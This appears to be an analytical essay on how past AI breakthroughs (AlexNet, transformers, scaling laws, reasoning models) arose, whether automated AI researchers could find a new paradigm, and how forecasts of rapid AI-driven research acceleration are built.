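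The network that changed their minds, later named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, contained little that was new. People had been training layered networks since the 1980s, and AlexNet ran on two ordinary gaming chips. Earlier networks had lacked enough computing power and data. Fei-Fei Li's group supplied the data with ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that web workers had sorted into about 22,000 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, ImageNet attracted little attention in the first couple of years after its 2009 release.

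A yearly contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among an entry's five best guesses. In 2012 Krizhevsky and his colleagues achieved an error rate of 15.3 per cent by averaging the predictions of seven neural networks. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, still well below the runner-up's 26.2. Sceptics wondered whether the method would also work for finding objects within a picture. Other groups soon showed that it did, and within a year or two the field had switched to neural networks.

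The decisive step was rejecting the assumption that people must design the features. LeCun, Hinton and a few others had rejected it long before, much as Aristarchus had rejected the motionless Earth, but they couldn't yet show that they were right. Li formulated a new problem, because nobody had asked for a dataset of that size. Hinton also credited choosing the problem and solving it to different people on his own team. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* quotes him as saying "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

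### A better translator

In 2017 most language systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running memory of it. Since 2014, translation programs had combined recurrence with attention, a way of looking back at the most relevant words. The transformer uses attention without recurrence, so it can process all the words at once during training.

Attention gives each pair of words a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a model is working out what "it" means in "the kettle whistled when it boiled", and scores "kettle" 2 and "whistled" 0. Ignoring the other words, the weight on "kettle" is

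e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39 ≈ 0.88.

The model then represents "it" as a mixture of 88 per cent "kettle" and 12 per cent "whistled". Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores.

The transformer's designers were trying to improve machine translation, which had standard test sentences and a standard score, BLEU, that measures overlap with human translations. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, reported a score of 28.4 for English to German, over 2 points better than any earlier system. Uszkoreit (2017), a co-author, also stressed in *Transformer*, a post announcing the paper, that the new design needed less computation to train and suited modern chips. Uszkoreit's father, a computational linguist, and some colleagues had doubted the design because it dropped the methods everyone was using.

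The team chose a known problem and solved it by rejecting the assumption that a good translation system needs recurrence. This is the most encouraging of the four cases for an automated researcher, because removing a component and measuring the effect is a routine experiment, and a program could check within days whether the change had worked. But deleting recurrence alone leaves the network unable to use word order. The designers had to add information about each word's position, so a researcher who gave up after the first bad result would have concluded that recurrence was necessary.

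Nobody could tell from the Transformer's BLEU score in 2017 how widely the design would spread. Its designers hoped to use it for images and sound, but other people turned it into general language models over the next three years.

### Measuring before spending

Many language researchers then expected progress to come mainly from better designs, or from building in more knowledge of grammar and meaning. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as the computing budget grew:

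error ∝ computing^(−0.05)

With ten times the computing, the error falls by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. With a thousand times the computing, it falls by 29 per cent. That looks like a small improvement for so much extra computing, and nobody knew which abilities a lower error would bring. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning, whatever its size.

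OpenAI built GPT-3 anyway, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It persuaded others because it could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, later called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

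Fitting the curve was the easy part. BACON searched for patterns of this kind once somebody had made the table, and researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. OpenAI's decisive step was to formulate a new problem, how much a fixed design would improve with a bigger budget alone, and then to bet a great deal of money on the answer. The team got part of that answer wrong by advising that most of a larger budget go into a bigger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. People call that correction "Chinchilla", after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

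### Models that reason before answering

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. On that year's AIME, a contest for strong American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results, which settled most doubts about whether the approach worked outside OpenAI.

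The main parts were all familiar. Researchers had known since 2022 that models did better when prompted to reason step by step, and reinforcement learning had already produced AlphaGo. In 2016, LeCun had compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake because a reward carries so little information. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, fewer than 1 per cent of batches of 64 attempts will contain a success, leaving training almost nothing to reward. If it succeeds one time in ten, nearly every batch will contain one. This is probably why the timing mattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

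Multi-step reasoning was one of the oldest problems in AI. OpenAI's decisive step was to choose this known problem just as models became good enough for the method to work. In the terms Jaffe and Sherburn used for TasteVal, the solution was composed rather than invented, but it was still very valuable. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

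### Were these revolutions?

AlexNet has the best claim to be a revolution in Kuhn's sense, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues call it a paradigm shift. It changed what vision researchers would accept as an answer. Before 2012, a reviewer could reject a paper on a neural network because it taught nobody how to design a vision system. A few years later, this objection would have sounded odd. The switch was so quick because both sides still agreed on how to count errors, a shared test that Copernicus did not have.

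The other three look more like large results of normal science. The transformer succeeded by the existing standards of machine translation, and o1 by those of a school exam. Scaling did not contradict any well-established theory. Together, however, the transformer and scaling did change the field, because one large model replaced separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, and much of the work on those systems became unnecessary. Kuhn expected a revolution to make some questions disappear. No single paper between 2017 and 2020 caused this change, which supports Toulmin's view that large changes can be built from small ones.

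Kuhn also expected that a crisis would usually come first. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) looked for signs of trouble in the abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. They used a language model to identify whether each paper relied on recurrence, disputed it or reported its limitations. Recurrent networks peaked at 43 per cent of the papers in 2016 and fell to 7 per cent by 2022. But complaints about recurrence never rose far enough above their earlier level to reach the researchers' alarm threshold, whereas complaints about hand-designed features in computer vision did. This fits the idea that only vision had something like a crisis, although authors may leave their doubts out of an abstract.

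Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also report that their method detected the shift to transformers in early 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper. However, the method's alarm goes off when a measure is unusually high, and the measure that triggered it was the share of papers relying on recurrence, which was then at its peak. Someone watching in 2016 would have learned that recurrent networks were very popular, but little about whether they would soon disappear.

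### Looking for revolutions in the shape of a literature

*Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues, September 2026) uses a more general method. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings end up close together. For each historical case, the researchers described ten concepts, such as deep learning and nine of its neighbours. They assigned each document to the concept it matched best, left out unclear ones, and calculated each concept's average position for each year.

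They then removed all the documents about one concept and measured how much the arrangement of the others changed. One measure was the overall spread of the concepts, and the other was the average distance between pairs. If a concept reorganised a field, removing it should make more difference after it emerged than before:

D = (average change after − average change before) ÷ typical yearly variation

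If removing a concept changes the spread by 0.01 before a given year and 0.04 after it, and the yearly variation is 0.01, then D is 3. The researchers tried many dividing years and kept the one that gave the target concept the largest D, positive or negative.

| Case | Dividing year | Size of D | Rank among ten concepts | Chance result for the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | 1902 | 7.61 | 1 | 0.08% |
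| Higgs mechanism | 1959 | 14.57 | 1 | 2% |
| Gödel's theorems | 1937 | 2.50 | 1 | 15% |
| Deep learning | 2011 | 3.13 | 1 | 8.8% |
| Attention | 2012 | 1.64 | 4 | 97% |

The last column shows how often randomly shuffled labels gave a maximum at least as large as the real one, across all concepts and years. Trying so many combinations makes a large D likely by chance, and only relativity and the Higgs mechanism pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The Higgs result is an error because it depends on one irrelevant 1956 paper about cosmic time, without which the concept drops from first place to eighth. Relativity is therefore the only convincing case of the five, and its result is based on 16 documents.

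For the AI cases, simpler tests found that removing the right papers mattered more than removing random ones. But in both cases a different concept had the largest D in the search. When the researchers repeated the work with five embedding models, deep learning came first with two and attention with one. The 2012 date for attention is also hard to believe, since it is two years before translation programs adopted attention and five before the transformer. Each yearly average includes only one year on either side, so the averaging can't explain the gap. The method assigned only 63 of 37,598 papers to attention, which is few for such a popular subject.

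Ntounis and colleagues say they are measuring when a community reorganises around an idea, not when somebody first has it. Their collection included Einstein's 1905 paper, but the paper did not match their description of special relativity closely enough to count. So even a much better version of the method would detect a new direction only after many people had taken it.

### A few large gains or many small ones

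These changes can also be assessed by how much computing they saved. By one well-known estimate, training a language model to the same standard took 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period to find out where the savings came from. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the change to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements used together reduced computing by a factor of only 7.9, because some of them overlapped.

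The researchers then made the models larger. Transformers pulled further ahead of LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, with an advantage that grew from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the trend gives these figures:

| Change | Computing saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times |
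| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

Since these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88 per cent. The total is much less certain. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930. Epoch AI discusses an earlier version in which the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate of growth, it would reach about 14,000 times at 10²³ operations, but with an exponent a quarter smaller it would reach only about 2,000. The experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of that scale, so nobody has checked which estimate is closer.

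*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, that the most important improvements tend to depend on scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. This seems to conflict with that conclusion, but he did not weight the improvements by how much each contributed, and half of the list could easily account for only a small part of the gain.

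Changes to the training text may matter more than either group allowed for. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. However, their comparison starts after the transformer was introduced and uses small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text. They add that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small-scale efficiency measurements miss.

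Scale matters more than other factors for the strongest models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that larger training budgets alone would have raised frontier benchmark scores by more than they actually rose, because other factors offset part of the gain. Among smaller models, however, training compute fell about fiftyfold between two models with nearly the same score, and methods private to one company contributed about as much to this drop as methods everyone shared.

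### What an automated researcher would have found

According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Amodei has said that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Matching one of the largest gains would take 13 of the smallest, even if none of them overlapped. An automated researcher that is good at experiments should find the small gains quickly. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that it could also test new selections of training text in the same way.

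If small changes supply only 12 per cent of progress, as Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest, finding them ten times as fast would roughly double the overall pace (0.12 × 10 + 0.88 = 2.08). If better text supplies a large share, as Patel and Han's results suggest, the speed-up would be greater.

An automated researcher might also have found the transformer. TasteVal's limit of forty hours on one H100 is enough for more than 10¹⁹ operations. At about that scale, the transformer already needed 20 to 50 times less computing than an LSTM, so its advantage would have been unmistakable. The automated researcher would still have needed a reason to try replacing the whole design and permission to do so, which TasteVal's published example does not give.

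Small experiments would have helped much less with Chinchilla, because the two ways of dividing a budget perform about equally well at the sizes OpenAI first tested and differ only in larger models. They would also have made reasoning training look useless. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas do the opposite, looking good at small scale and failing at large scale. Researchers therefore have to decide which ideas deserve an expensive test before small experiments can show which ones work, and TasteVal doesn't measure that decision.

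AlexNet would have been the hardest of the four for such a machine. In 2008, careful experiments on the small image collections then available could have favoured hand-designed features, because deep networks needed far more examples to show their advantage. Better experimental skill would only have led to the wrong conclusion sooner. Correcting it required years of labelling millions of images before anyone could know whether this would help, and Li's work on this improved no score available at the time.

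## Whether transformative AI needs a new approach that automated research cannot find

If automated researchers could have missed deep neural networks, they could also miss whatever AI needs next. This suggests an argument against expecting transformative AI soon:

1. Transformative AI needs a new paradigm, which researchers will not reach by improving today's language models.
2. Automated researchers speed up only normal science.
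3. So automating AI research will not bring transformative AI much sooner.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because faster normal science might also lead people to the new paradigm sooner. The argument also depends on what "transformative" means, since AI could transform the economy while lacking abilities that every child has.

### What language models may lack

People who think that a new approach is necessary, or that current models lack something basic, disagree about what is missing.

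| Person | What language models lack | What should replace or extend them |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A grasp of the physical world that lets them foresee the results of actions | Networks that predict an abstract description of what happens next |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from the results of their own actions | Agents that learn continually from experience |
| François Chollet | Learning a new skill from a few examples | Neural networks combined with a search for short programs |
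| Steven Byrnes | Building up new knowledge without human-written material | A learning algorithm closer to the brain's |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Getting better at a job over months | No particular design |

LeCun's diagnosis resembles Zahavy's claim that models have only words about falling. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of system he describes. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks a learner should get its knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, put a version of the objection to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, though he said Sutton might not phrase it that way. Patel's version was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

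Chollet's case shows how hard it is to say what counts as a new approach. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles called ARC, in which the solver must infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them, and in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved more than 75 per cent. Chollet regarded o3 as a different kind of model, not just a larger version of the earlier ones. But developers built it by combining familiar methods at the right moment. If transformative AI needs only new approaches of that sort, the first premise is true but does not support the conclusion.

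Byrnes, who studies AI safety with ideas from neuroscience, expects a more radical change. He points out that people developed language, science and industry without any outside supply of training data, whereas language models start from what people have already worked out. He expects a different algorithm to do what people did. Needing a new paradigm doesn't necessarily mean a long wait, however. Byrnes argued in 2025 that a small group might find the algorithm, that it might need fairly little computing power, and that progress could be extremely fast once it was found.

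Patel's complaint comes from employing people. He told Amodei that models might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, but that he couldn't help them improve as he would a human employee. He repeats the complaint in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI can do the research that would supply the missing ability.

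### Why Amodei thinks the gaps may not matter

In 2017 Amodei wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in early 2026 he said he still believed it. It holds that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the training stable. He says reinforcement learning now improves with scale the same way learning to predict text did.

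Amodei answers the complaint about practice environments by comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 did after learning from a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his view, a spreadsheet exercise is therefore meant to help produce general skill.

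On learning at work, Amodei replies that a model can take in a great deal within one session. Models could already read about a million tokens at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read a million words, and six months of full-time work is roughly 1,000 hours. By that crude measure, a session would have to be about 15 times as long to hold what Patel's editor learns in half a year. Amodei calls longer sessions an engineering problem. Patel replied that people report worse performance when models use very long texts. Amodei thinks this may happen because developers train on shorter ones.

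Amodei thought broad training and learning within a session "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses, and that there was a good chance models would learn on the job within a year or two anyway. He was still unsure about work that is hard to check, such as making a discovery like CRISPR. He was more confident that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without learning on the job. If so, AI might transform the economy before it has the ability Patel wants, which would make the first premise false.

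The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also expects no long wait for a new paradigm. Its model of AI progress has three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and an intelligence explosion in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Finding a new paradigm is not a separate stage. One defence of leaving it out is that past trends already include changes such as the transformer and reasoning training, so extending the trends allows for more of them. But this defence works only if the next change is about as hard to find as the earlier ones, which Byrnes would dispute.

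No experiment has settled the first premise. The record since 2024 somewhat supports Amodei's view, because more training overcame several supposed limits of language models, including their failure on Chollet's original puzzles. But as Patel's video editor example illustrates, success on hard, checkable problems doesn't guarantee ordinary competence at a job.

### Whether AI research needs new theory

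The second premise is that automated researchers speed up only normal science. Patel accepts something close to this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), but thinks AI research needs little beyond normal science. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of the results in mathematics.

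Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concedes that the ability still matters most in mathematics, where people value a solved problem mainly for the ideas it brings. But he argues that AI companies have the opposite priorities. They want whatever trains a better model, and deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. A machine that tries thousands of plausible changes would therefore be far more valuable in AI than in mathematics.

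Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already noticed the advantages of attention. That supports Patel's claim about the transformer, but the same history includes Li's image collection, which did not improve any existing score when she began it.

Cindy Wu objected on the social network X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Somebody has to define a measure before anyone can improve it, and she wrote that turning a fuzzy idea into a measure that a machine can't cheat is most of the work of making general AI. Patel answered that AI researchers already have a good measure, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Patel also answered that they can use tests that apply to any approach, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system that has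 read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

Prediction error doesn't resolve Wu's objection when the question is whether to abandon language models, because it measures how well a system predicts text and LeCun's design is not meant to do that. An automated researcher that aimed to reduce this error would discard his approach at the first comparison. The video game test is much fairer, and it measures the efficient learning that Chollet says is missing. But an early version of the right approach could do badly at games for years, just as deep networks performed worse than hand-designed features until they had enough data.

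Patel also argues that a real improvement in learning shows up in many places, as the transformer and reasoning training did. This is a good reason to think a narrow test can reveal a general advance, but it doesn't show that someone relying on such tests would have known at the time which narrow success mattered.

### Whether faster normal science leads to the next approach

Suppose transformative AI does need a new approach, and automated research cannot find it. Kuhn thought that people who work within a tradition are the ones who discover its failures, so automated researchers might still discover the failures of language models sooner.

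Developers train language models on far more language than a person hears, a well-known difference that may point to a failure of the current approach. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and even one trillion is nearly 7,000 times as many. Amodei calls the difference "a genuine puzzle" but guesses that it doesn't matter. He may be right, just as physicists were right not to abandon Newton's theory over the Moon's perigee. But the example shows that someone has to explain an anomaly as well as find it. If cheaper computing keeps making wasteful learning affordable, companies will have less reason to explain the difference, even if their AI systems repeatedly expose it.

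A more promising reply is that when experiments take little compute, researchers can try directions that nobody would stake a career on. If each unlikely direction has a one in 1,000 chance of working, trying 50 gives about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success, and trying 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance. If each attempt took 40 GPU-hours, as in TasteVal, 1,000 attempts would take 40,000 GPU-hours, or four hours on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

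Training one model on the same cluster for 30 days would use 7.2 million GPU-hours, as much as 180,000 of the small experiments. So a company can test almost any idea whose value shows up in small experiments, but very few that need a large training run, as Chinchilla and reasoning training did. The calculation also holds only if the 1,000 attempts differ from one another, and the studies of AI-generated research ideas found that models repeat themselves and tend towards the same kinds of proposal.

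There is now some evidence on how tightly computing power limits research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes AI improving AI as a loop in which better models do more research work, which makes research more effective, which produces better models. He concludes that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, since the extra work did speed up progress. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he always thought more plausible. He also says that many new algorithms may emerge only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if companies couldn't keep building bigger systems. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

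### The local minimum

Mohamed Mabrok of Qatar University provides a general reason why faster research might stay in the wrong place. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, published in April, compares science to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction reduces the error most. He writes it as

f(next) = f(now) − η × slope of C at f(now).

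Here f is a scientific framework, C measures how much it fails to explain, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures, and η is how fast the community absorbs small changes. The method stops at a local minimum, where no small change reduces C, though a much better framework may exist elsewhere.

As a toy example, suppose today's approach scores 85 on some test and can reach 90 with further tuning, while a rival approach scores 40 but would reach 100 after 1,000 experiments. A researcher who always picks the approach with the better score will never work on the rival. If automation made this researcher 20 times faster, they would reach 90 sooner but still never reach 100. To reach 100, someone has to keep working on the rival through hundreds of experiments while it still scores lower.

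Mabrok names several forces that keep scientists working within their current approaches. People find some kinds of explanation more natural than others. Notation and mathematical tools make some questions easy to ask. Reviewers, funders and teachers reward work in the established style, and wars and rivalries between states push research in particular directions. One of his examples is geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878 as a single language for several kinds of geometric calculation. Physicists instead adopted Josiah Willard Gibbs's vector calculus, which was less general but easier to teach. David Hestenes revived Clifford's system in the 1960s, but most physics students still don't learn it.

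AI seems badly placed to escape such traps, since it learns from the writing of people who are in them. Mabrok calls this the "bootstrap paradox" and gives five reasons why it need not be fatal:

- The training text includes abandoned ideas, which a model could match with current problems.
- It also includes records of failure, and a pattern in the failures might show where a framework is weak.
- A model has no career, grant or nationality to protect.
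- A model can manipulate formal systems without the habits that a mathematician's training leaves.
- People could ask a model to develop a science from a different historical starting point.

The first reason is the most convincing, because models have already done something similar in mathematics, when they connected the unit distance problem with a theorem from 1964. The third is doubtful. A model has no career, but it learned from millions of people who did, and developers then rewarded it for answers that other people liked. Its training data will also contain fewer pages supporting an approach that went out of fashion in the 1970s, regardless of why that happened.

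Mabrok also sees a danger that AI will make the current framework harder to leave. If AI makes work within that framework much more productive, researchers give up more by leaving it. This describes AI research well. Every gain in training language models raises the standard that a rival approach has to meet, and the company that makes the gain will want to use its chips to pursue the next one.

However, his case has a serious weakness because nobody can measure how far a field is from a framework that nobody has found. A field with no better alternative would look the same to the people working in it. One of his examples is also out of date. He suggested that problems such as the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, which he listed as unsolved, might be hard partly because of the way physicists describe fluids. Five months later, an AI system solved that problem as stated, without needing a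 different description of fluids, though turbulence may still need one.

### If people choose and machines do the rest

The last reply to the argument is that automated researchers need not find the new approach. People can choose the directions, and machines can do everything else. How much this helps depends on how long the human part takes. If choosing directions takes a share s of the time and AI makes the rest k times as fast, then

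speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s at 10 per cent and k at 20, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.045), or 6.9. With s at 50 per cent, it is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.025), or 1.9. If AI also helps people choose twice as fast, the 0.5 falls to 0.25 and the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.025), or 3.6.

The table applies these figures to an imaginary case in which transformative AI is 20 years away at today's pace.

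| Share of time spent finding directions | Speed-up if AI doesn't help with that part | Years left | Speed-up if AI doubles the speed of that part | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 18.1 | 2.2 | 9.1 |

The claim "not much sooner" is true only near the bottom of the table. Even if half the remaining time is spent finding the right direction and AI doesn't help with that, automation still saves more than nine years. To defend the claim, a sceptic has to argue that finding the new approach takes nearly all the time and that AI hardly helps with it.

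Nobody has measured the share of time that researchers spend finding a direction, which is different from the share they spend planning. A team might choose a direction in an afternoon and then take five years to discover that the choice was wrong. The formula counts those five years as time spent finding a direction, to the extent that faster experiments would not have shortened them.

METR's figures set a rough limit on one kind of progress. If the work that AI doesn't accelerate originally took a share s of the time, the total speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ s, however fast AI does the rest. So if AI has already made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, that share can be at most 59 per cent. But METR measured improvement on well-defined tasks within the current approach, so we can infer little from this about how long it takes to find another one. In early 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models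 gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months before.

The automation of AI research can be measured better. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes a new way to track it, named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines automation as full if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent. This clearly tests whether machines can continue the current work. It could miss the loss of the people who choose directions, because benchmark scores might keep rising for years on a path those people would have abandoned.

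### One number for taste

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict in the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

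This was a large change from August, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds more than anything else. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the doubling in pace, which the forecasters convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

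They then estimated the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up for each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
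| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods extend the same recent burst of progress. Another problem is that the date in the last row comes from simulated histories that the forecasters had thought very unlikely, since they kept only the few that matched METR's estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

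The forecast depends heavily on research taste. The model rates an AI's taste relative to human researchers, in standard deviations, and assumes it rises by about 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the typical run that fits METR's estimate, AI had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. About one researcher in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above the median. If progress now runs at twice the 2025 pace, AI would reach that level in six months, which is why the dates fall so early in 2027.

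Treating taste as a single quantity assumes that judgement about experiments and judgement about directions improve together. Jaffe and Sherburn regard taste as a key input to such forecasts, but they measured only judgement about experiments. The weak results on choosing between research proposals suggest that the two have not improved together.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested how much this matters by splitting taste in two. One part is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one. The other is judging whether the measured gain has any real value, which he calls validity. Suppose a change improves a small model by 10 per cent, half of that survives at full scale, and two-fifths of what survives is useful outside the test. The real gain is 2 per cent. An AI that became perfect at predicting what survives would raise this to 4 per cent and still waste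 most of its effort.

He let the first kind of judgement rise by 3 standard deviations a year, as in the AI Futures model, but validity by only 0.5. In his model, AI that outperforms top experts then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both rise by 3. The exact dates deserve little weight, because the 0.5 is his assumption and he built the model with help from Claude Fable 5.2, but the comparison is still informative. When validity improves a sixth as fast, the result is delayed by only 20 months, because people and faster experiments make up for much of the weakness.

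Neither version can settle whether a new paradigm is necessary, because both assume that enough judgement and enough experiments will lead to the goal. If there is a limit to what language models can do, a researcher with excellent taste might recognise it sooner but still not get past it.

The evidence behind the forecast also comes mostly from one company. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration falls from 2 to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it also says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations. Some observers accept that AI is speeding up research but expect less to follow. In March, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) predicted a year or more of rapid progress but no fast take-off.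 Lambert found another big step by language models hard to imagine, but the autumn's results in mathematics were such a step by most standards.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates have changed within months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they revised this to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, the group thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

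These forecasts are at least easy to check, because they are about the near future. If AI makes research several times faster during 2027 and models still can't learn a job the way Patel's editors do, the case for a missing paradigm will be much stronger than it is now. If an automated researcher finds a way to give models that ability, the second premise will be false.
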